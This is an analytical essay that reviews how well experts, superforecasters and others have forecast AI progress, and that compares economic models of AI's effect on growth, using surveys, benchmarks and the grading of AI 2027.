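AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the probability at 2.3%, which gives them a Brier score of (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95. Experts had put it at 8.6%, which gives them (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84. Both scores are close to 1, the worst possible.

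The experts had given the outcome nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it, yet the two groups' Brier scores differ by only 0.12. If AI had failed, the scores would have been even closer, at 0.007 for the experts and 0.0005 for the superforecasters. The Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities, so it is poorly suited to judging forecasts of rare disasters.

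The four questions are also not independent tests. The same rapid improvement in language models after 2022 raised all four results, so anyone who failed to predict it would have been wrong on every question.

The experts' advantage on AI disappeared in the overall results partly because of climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove CO2 from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both subjects, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology. Some of their success on AI may therefore come from a general tendency to expect fast technological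 progress.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which such rules predict well. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

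### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025 the Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, made up of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Only 20 of the industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies. The Institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or by doing very well on a public forecasting site.

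The typical expert on the panel spends 44 minutes on a survey, about three times as long as the AI Impacts survey takes. For most numerical questions, panellists give a middle estimate, a low estimate that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high estimate that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. They also write down their reasons. Subjects have included electricity use, AI companions and hiring at technology companies, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* adds questions about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population.

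Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the spread in the experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between people, so even knowing which experts to trust would leave a wide range. Professional background explained little of the disagreement. Economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists on this panel gave similar forecasts, contrary to the popular picture of sceptical economists and excited engineers.

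Events have already overtaken several of the panel's forecasts:

| Question | Median expert forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
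| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 60% chance by 2040 | OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026 |

The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* presents it as a sign that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader replied that the test had only 15 problems, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while earlier models together had solved three.

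The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) collected experts' answers to the Millennium Prize question in August and September 2025. The median expert's probability of 60% by 2040 earns a Brier score of 0.16. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and score below 0.04, while another quarter gave less than 30% and score above 0.49. The panel did better than the AI researchers whose median date for a similar result was 2054. But a probability for 2040 doesn't show how many experts thought a solution was possible within about a year of the survey.

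Early results like these may overstate how much the panel underestimates AI progress. If an expert forecasts a score of 33% for 2030 and a model reaches it in 2025, we already know the forecast was too low. If scores stop rising instead, nobody can confirm that the forecast was too high until 2030. The first long-range questions to be settled will therefore mostly be ones where progress was faster than the experts expected.

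In the June 2026 timelines, the median expert's date of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, as do the Forecasting Research Institute's figures of a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers, but they imply that the panel's even-odds date for AGI is some years after 2050.

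Superforecasters have changed their minds more than experts. In 2025, and again nine months later, the Institute asked panellists to rate AI's effects by 2040 on the journalist Nate Silver's ten-point scale of technologies, where 8 is comparable to electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The median superforecaster now expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert expects. This reverses the 2022 pattern, though the superforecasters in the two projects may not be the same people.

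### Questions that the panel itself will settle

In its first survey, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. The report said that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. But LEAP had asked experts to predict "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030.

The share of panellists expected to choose a scenario is different from the probability of that scenario, as Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win the election. Similarly, an expert who expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid" has not given rapid progress a 23% chance.

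The pseudonymous critic titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the answers could be. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The share that the expert should expect is:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

So an expert would have answered 36% if they understood the question and 23% if they misread it. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Nobody knows how many others did, so the published average is hard to interpret.

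The Institute corrected the wording of its report but defended the question. Its researchers want to score the panel, and in 2030 people may still disagree about which scenario came true, but a count of panellists' votes gives a definite answer. They also said that the report's main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence, which titotal accepted. titotal suggested asking experts directly what they believe, then adding separate questions that the Institute can score.

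Bouchard also complained that experts could choose nothing slower than the slow scenario, in which household robots unload dishwashers and AI does about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Experts who expected little progress might therefore have taken that scenario as the normal case. Better wording would not fix this problem. One of the report's writers replied that panellists only had to choose the closest match, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already happened.

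The June 2026 question on AGI also depends on the panel's opinion, because AGI will count as having arrived when more than half of the panellists agree that it exists. The question asks for the probability of that event, which avoids the confusion between a share and a chance. But a panellist who expects AGI in 2035 and thinks colleagues will be slow to admit it should give a date later than 2035. One question in the 2022 tournament depended on one person's opinion. It asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

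Some psychologists score forecasters against one another instead of waiting for outcomes. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* describes methods that compare each person's forecast with the group's combined forecast. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) list such measures among the ways to find skilled forecasters when questions take years to close. These measures work when the group is roughly right. But in 2022, a participant who gave AI a 40% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 would have looked like one of the worst forecasters in the tournament.

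### One year ahead

A survey in which every question closes on the same date avoids the bias towards early surprises. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran one for the end of 2025 and attracted 421 forecasters, mostly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they were far more confident of rapid progress than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

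| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
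| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with two almost exactly right and only one, for Cybench, badly wrong. The forecasters did worse on AI revenue and public concern about AI. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Part of this error came from the survey's starting revenue figure, which was several months old. They also expected much more public concern than there was.

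The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise the danger ratings it gives its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three ratings by one company are little evidence, but they fit the general pattern that forecasters did best when they had a clear trend to extend.

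### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* tells one detailed story and gives no probabilities for individual events, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, instead compared how fast each quantity in the scenario had changed with how fast they had predicted it would. A ratio of 1 means progress was on schedule, and 0.5 means it was half as fast as predicted.

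The AI 2027 team put progress during 2025 at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted. Later data raised this to about 75% by July 2026. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. It also had OpenAI worth $500 billion by June, which did not happen until October. AI sped up research less than the scenario had assumed. The team's estimates of that speed-up for the end of 2025 were close to their original figures for the start of the scenario, mostly because they had lowered their estimate for early 2025. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year against a prediction of $18 billion.

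They averaged the results within categories first, which gave an overall figure of 58% to 66%, depending on the type of average. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered that method worse. They graded METR's time horizon in two ways. It was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error.

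Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, although they released every prediction and verdict in a spreadsheet, and their headline figure is less favorable to them than the alternatives. The larger limitation is that they could grade only the scenario's early predictions. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted speed, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. Successful predictions of revenue and benchmark scores for 2025 only weakly support those dates, because the scenario's later events depend on AI speeding up its own development.

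### Company leaders and Todd's ranking

The heads of AI companies have made bolder forecasts than most of the panel, often in interviews and rarely with a probability. AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades what it calls the loudest public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 had come true. Three of the four misses came from company leaders. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code that year, and OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce. The fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

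A list of attention-grabbing predictions will contain more misses than a fair sample would. The grades also depend on how strictly the grader reads the original words, and two graders reached opposite verdicts on similar claims about 2025. Altman's forecast was counted as a miss, although he had written only that agents "may" join the workforce that year, which is almost impossible to get wrong. *AI 2027* described the AI systems of 2025 as working more like employees, and Lifland and Kokotajlo marked that as fairly accurate.

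Todd rates the company leaders more highly. His October 2026 comparison, which covers about 18 months, ranks them as the most accurate group, followed by AI experts, with superforecasters and the public furthest behind. The superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd suggests that a reader would have done well to assume that whatever the company leaders expected within six months would take between six and 18 months.

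Most forecasters were right about the wider economy. They expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none.

Todd chose which forecasts to rank, and the groups did not all answer the same questions. He had also argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he had some reason to welcome evidence of fast progress. But he also graded his own five formal forecasts and found that three fell within the ranges he had given and two were much too slow. One of his mistakes, which is easy to repeat, was to treat going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark like going from 10% to 12%. On many benchmarks, it takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

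The tournament and Todd's comparison agree that AI experts did better than superforecasters on AI, though both cover a period of unusually fast progress.

### From one year to several decades

Forecasting skill exists at short range. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, by Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, uses two seasons of a geopolitical tournament to study what identifies good forecasters, and notes growing evidence that people with accurate records tend to keep them. AI systems are now roughly as good as superforecasters on short-range questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Neither source shows that this skill extends to forecasts for 2050 or 2100.

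The best direct evidence is discouraging. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 closed questions with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so nobody could have used accuracy on those questions to decide whether to believe the high estimates or the low ones. Similarly, Epoch AI found that people in the 2025 survey who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

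This can happen because forecasters may agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, of the *AI 2027* group, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil could expect the same benchmark gains as Lifland but consider them weaker evidence that AGI is close. A year of benchmark results can't settle that disagreement, even if both predict the scores accurately.

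Luke Muehlhauser searched for past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and reported in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that it was difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to check, and few came with probabilities. They could also rarely be compared with a simple rule such as "no change", so a correct forecast might just have been easy to make. His findings don't settle whether people can forecast decades ahead.

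Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters and who is now the Institute's chief scientist, has been more pessimistic about long-range forecasting. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner wrote that experts' accuracy in his earlier research fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. They knew of no evidence that anyone could predict more than the obvious about political or economic events ten years ahead.

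Tetlock and colleagues later found an exception. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023) scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years away. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders, even at short range. Accuracy also fell faster over longer time spans for borders than for nuclear weapons.

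So long-range forecasting has some promise in some subjects, and short-range results may show which ones are worth attempting. By that standard, the AI experts' better results in the tournament are mildly encouraging. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly. A weapons programme takes years and usually leaves signs that a specialist can recognise, whereas METR's time horizon has been doubling every few months.

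### Whether probabilities of catastrophe are any use

Forecasts of human extinction from AI are the hardest to check. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that governments should not base decisions on them. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction. Nor does anyone have a theory of AI comparable to the laws of motion, which astronomers can use to calculate the chance of an asteroid strike. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argued that nobody can demonstrate skill at judging events that are unique or extremely rare.

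*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the tournament's median expert gave human extinction from any cause by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster 1%. To tell which figure was better calibrated, someone would need roughly a hundred independent events of the same kind, to see whether about six of them happened or about one.

People's estimates of such small chances are also unstable. Bouchard cites a 2023 study by the Institute that asked people for the chance of extinction by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. An Institute researcher replied that very low probabilities are known to be hard to measure, and that this does not mean every survey question is equally sensitive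 to its wording.

Earlier in 2024, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had defended giving probabilities for one-off events. His *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that a number is a clear way of saying how likely someone thinks an event is, and that people who avoid numbers still make the judgement, but in vaguer words. It also argues that someone who has been well calibrated on many different one-off events deserves some trust on the next one.

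The evidence from the tournament weakens his second point more than his first. A number makes a disagreement easier to see, even if it is a poor estimate. But the people with the best short-range records disagreed about the long-range risks, so no one could tell from those records whose estimate to trust.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would still help if the risk were negligible. That works for measures with few drawbacks, such as better cybersecurity. But a measure with large drawbacks, such as a long pause in AI development, would be worthwhile only if the danger were above some level. Officials considering such a measure have to judge whether the danger is above that level, even if they reject every published probability.

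Their objection also doesn't apply to every forecast about AI. Narayanan is one of the researchers behind the LEAP report, and most of its questions have outcomes that people can check. A forecast of when AGI will arrive falls somewhere in between, since people will be able to check it only once.

### What a hindcast can test

Climate scientists also make projections that they can't check for decades, and they partly make up for this with hindcasts, which test a model against past climate. People can't test their own judgment this way because they can't forget the past five years, but someone could test a written model. For example, they could give the AI Futures Model only the data available in 2021 and compare its output with what followed. This would be a weak test, since METR's time-horizon data begin in 2019 and the model's developers already knew most of what happened after 2021 when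 they built it.

A hindcast also tests a mechanism, such as the link between greenhouse gases and temperature, that should still operate in 2100. When old climate projections were wrong, Hausfather and colleagues could separate errors in the assumed emissions from errors in the physics. A forecaster's score measures only the overall judgement. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for Olympiad gold doesn't show whether they expected too little computing power, expected too few new training methods or overestimated how hard the mathematics would be for AI. LEAP's forecasters explained their answers in writing, producing 1.7 million words in the first three surveys, which may make some of their errors easier to trace.

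Researchers have compared both climate and AI forecasts with the assumption that nothing would change. The 17 old climate projections did much better than that assumption, but individual participants in the 2022 tournament did not beat it. The comparison is partly unfair, because global temperature was rising steadily, while many of the tournament's questions were about rare events.

The tournament's next questions close in 2030 and cover global temperature as well as AI, so the same people will have scores in both subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether those who do well over five to eight years hold different views about the long-term risks, which they forecast 78 years ahead, to 2100.

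## Forecasts of the economic and social effects

Someone who knew exactly what AI could do in 2035 still couldn't predict how rich or how unequal the world would be. Employers have to buy an AI system, retrain their staff and reorganise the work, and they often need new equipment or software before they see a return. Governments may also restrict its use. If the law requires a human judge, for example, an AI can't replace one even if it drafts excellent judgments.

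Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ widely. Markus' Academy's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026), a summary of a talk by the economist Nick Bloom, contrasts two of them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic projects growth of 10–20% a year, while the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates about 0.5% of extra growth in total over a decade. At 10% a year, an economy is 2.6 times as large after ten years, and at 20% it is 6.2 times as large.

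### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper he first circulated in 2024, divides the economy into tasks. He then applies a version of Hulten's theorem, which shows how savings in parts of an economy add up to a gain for the whole:

productivity gain = share of GDP from the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If AI affects tasks worth 5% of GDP over ten years and makes them 14% cheaper on average, productivity rises by 0.05 × 0.14, or 0.7%. That is close to Acemoglu's result. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts his result at about 0.07 percentage points a year. His number is small because he judged most of the tasks AI could affect to be of low value, hard to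 automate reliably, or both.

Other economists have questioned those inputs. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, note that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel made different empirical choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's.

AI has also improved a great deal since 2024. METR's 50% time horizon rose from about two hours in August 2025 to about a working week in November 2026, so AI must now be able to do more work, at least in software. If AI affected tasks worth 30% of GDP and cut their cost by 30%, the gain would be 9% over ten years, about thirteen times Acemoglu's result but less than one percentage point a year.

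The formula is an approximation for small changes. It only adds up savings on existing tasks, so no inputs can make it produce explosive growth. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this leaves out the most important ways AI could affect growth, including through research. It argues that productivity growth could double even if AI only made research rely more heavily on computing.

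According to Digital Today, Acemoglu told MIT Technology Review in May 2026 that his view was largely unchanged, and pointed out that studies had not yet found a clear effect of AI on employment or layoffs.

### How growth could become explosive

Growth of 30% a year would double the world economy every 2.6 years, compared with every 35 years at 2%. Models that allow such growth assume that AI can replace workers altogether.

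In ordinary growth models, extra machines bring smaller and smaller gains, because there are only so many people to work with them. If machines can do all the work, including building more machines, that limit disappears and the economy can grow as fast as it reinvests:

growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out each year

Suppose an economy invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital a year to wear, and gets 40 cents of output a year from each dollar of capital. It grows by 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3% a year. To grow by 30% a year, it would need $1.75 of output a year from each dollar of capital, or a much higher rate of investment. Full automation makes explosive growth possible, but the machines also have to be cheap relative to what they produce. An AI system that did skilled work for a small fraction of a salary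 might meet that condition.

Trammell and Korinek reviewed models of this kind and conclude that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it on its own. Wages could rise or fall, because workers would receive a much smaller share of a much larger output.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model how automating research could affect economic growth. In their model, advances in one field help researchers in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six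 years.

A singularity here is a date at which growth in the model becomes infinite. No real economy could grow infinitely fast, so the result means growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several inputs to AI research that could run short: people for the work AI can't do, computing power for experiments and training, and data.

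### Weak links

A hospital with instant, free paperwork can still treat only as many patients as its nurses can look after. Jones and Tonetti, two Stanford economists, call tasks like nursing "weak links" and argue that they will hold back growth for a long time. They calculate what would happen if machines could do some tasks in unlimited quantity while everything else stayed the same:

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

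Here s is the share of GDP that those tasks account for today. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, every task is essential. The formula gives these increases in output:

| Tasks that machines do without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

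Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.3, so even unlimited cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. Unlimited output on 95% of tasks would make the economy about 3.6 times as large. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5% of tasks, such as helping a confused dementia patient through the night.

Their full model adds a feedback loop in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. They ran it with two settings. In the first, machines improve faster than people by 3.6 percentage points a year, the gap they estimate for American private business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. In the second, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10%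 by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

How fast machines improve determines whether growth is ordinary or explosive, and that speed is hard to measure. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated each year, a step they call "heroic". If firms really automated at half the estimated rate, the minimum estimate of the gap for private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. They describe their numbers as preliminary.

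Davidson and colleagues also allow for bottlenecks, but find that growth can still explode if automation advances fast enough. Both teams' models can therefore produce either outcome, and much depends on how quickly the last tasks that need people disappear. Economic statistics may not soon show which outcome to expect, because in Jones and Tonetti's slower case, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether or not machines can eventually do everything.

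### The same questions for economists and AI specialists

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average. Participants forecast US GDP growth, first as they expected it and then assuming "rapid" AI progress. In that scenario, by 2030 AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, can finish years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

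| Median forecast of yearly GDP growth | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | 2025–29, if progress is rapid | 2045–49, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

None of the median forecasts comes close to explosive growth, even with AI that can do most of what people do. The economists' 3.5% is below the American average of about 4% between 1951 and 1973. They expected larger changes in employment and wealth inequality. If AI progressed rapidly, they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of that drop, or some 10 million jobs. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth, up from 71% in 2023.

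The economists expected AI to improve. On average they gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, including only 14% for rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises why they still expected near-normal economic growth. Many wrote that earlier technologies had taken decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. The people with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs.

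Karger and colleagues also worked out where the economists' disagreement came from. Differences over which scenario would happen accounted for 0.3% of the total variation in their growth forecasts for 2030, while differences over what growth would be within a scenario accounted for 16%. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. These figures contradict the economist Tom Cunningham's argument that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve.

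The method may exaggerate the contrast. "Rapid" covers everything from AI that barely meets the description to AI far beyond it, so two people who agree on the chance of rapid progress may be imagining very different AI. The survey counts that difference as a disagreement about economics. But the answers of the Institute's monthly panel to similar questions in February 2026 support the finding. Its members gave rapid progress a higher chance than the survey's respondents had, yet their economic forecasts were much the same.

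The low response rate is another reason for caution, since only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted finished the survey. Participants also saw charts of past growth while they answered, which may have kept their forecasts close to the historical average. The AI experts included only 27 people from industry, and the survey did not require them to explain why an economy with machines that could do most jobs would grow at 5% a year rather than 30%.

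### How fast AI will spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow diffusion in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and expect AI's main effects to take decades, because organisations and laws adapt slowly however quickly the technology improves. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little until they rearranged their factories around many small motors. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity.

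Sarma and colleagues also point out the limits of this comparison. AI companies can deliver a new model over the internet almost at once, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch. AI might also help with its own adoption. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander notes that a company adopting computers had to hire specialists to run them, but a capable enough AI could connect itself to the company's systems and train the staff.

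Alexander gives a 50% chance that it will take less than ten years to get from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them, and a 25% chance that it will take less than three. He estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most jobs once they had become invaluable. He considers regulation the main reason AI could take longer than ten years.

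Alexander also expects AI to surpass the best human experts in most fields within about four years of reaching that first threshold. If so, much better systems would arrive while employers were still adopting the earlier ones. This seriously weakens the comparison with electricity, since electric motors never became able to redesign the factory. But Alexander's figures are personal estimates, and he calls ten years a "naive median".

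Revenue supports the case for fast diffusion. Alexander notes that AI companies have grown faster than personal-computer companies did at the same stage. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue passed $100 billion a year in July 2026, but that is only about a third of 1% of American GDP, and some of it comes from other countries. Use at work was also low in 2024, when generative AI assisted about 3% of work hours, according to an estimate given by Karger and colleagues. Their median economist expected that share to reach 10% by 2030 and 40% by 2050.

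AI has already raised American GDP through investment. *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (Estevao, 2026) reports that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 16.5% higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and that growth would have been markedly weaker without AI. But a new data centre adds to GDP when a company builds it, whether or not anyone later uses it productively.

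Signs of higher productivity are more recent. Imas updates his review, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, as evidence arrives. He at first found that gains measured in individual studies were not showing up in national statistics, but he changed his assessment in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the American figures. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that the United States was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase", when firms begin to benefit from their earlier spending. He added that confirming a trend would take several more periods of strong growth.

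The evidence on jobs is mixed. Karger and colleagues cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall among young workers, but it was not linked to whether their employers had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

These figures suggest that a delay as long as electricity's is unlikely in buying AI, but still possible in reorganising work around it. A company can subscribe to a chatbot in an afternoon, but changing how it divides work among its staff can take years. Forecasters therefore need to track productivity as well as revenue, although productivity figures arrive late and are often revised.

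### Climate economics has a similar problem

Climate economists also disagree more about effects than climate scientists do about the physics. They dispute whether a hotter year lowers output once or also slows later growth. Forecasts of AI's economic effects differ in much the same way. Acemoglu's formula gives a one-time gain, whereas in models of explosive growth AI raises the growth rate. Over several decades, an effect on the growth rate matters more than the size of the first gain.

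Climate scientists can project temperature without knowing how much damage the warming will do. AI forecasters can't separate AI's abilities from its economic effects as easily, because AI companies pay for computing power with revenue and investors' money. If AI spread slowly and earned little, its abilities would probably improve more slowly too.

Some researchers now borrow tools from climate economics. *GATE* (2025) describes an integrated assessment model of AI automation, similar to the models behind emissions scenarios. The model includes several bottlenecks but leaves out regulations that might keep certain jobs for people. It uses a single fixed number for how well human and AI labour work together. According to Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026), the OECD estimated productivity gains separately for slow, medium and fast AI adoption. Like a climate projection,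 each estimate depends on a stated assumption about adoption, so economists could later check whether the adoption rate or the predicted gain was wrong.

### Politics and society

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the economic gains from AI but may bring the dangers forward, because damaging one link can be enough to cause great harm. For example, someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to attack the financial system long before AI had transformed the rest of the economy.

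Political effects are harder to forecast because there is often no trend to extend. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records on AI capabilities have done worse on politics and culture. The main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021). Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into agents and came close on the size of the largest training run in 2024. But he also expected a surge in AI propaganda, an internet split into ideological blocs, and AI that changed people's political views. He has since said the propaganda was less severe than he feared and that he was probably wrong about persuasion.

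Nardo finds the same pattern in *AI 2027*, which predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. Both examples involve Kokotajlo, and nobody scored the predictions against a simple rule, so they are weak evidence about forecasters in general. The survey for the end of 2025 gives Nardo some support, because its participants predicted benchmark scores better than public concern about AI.

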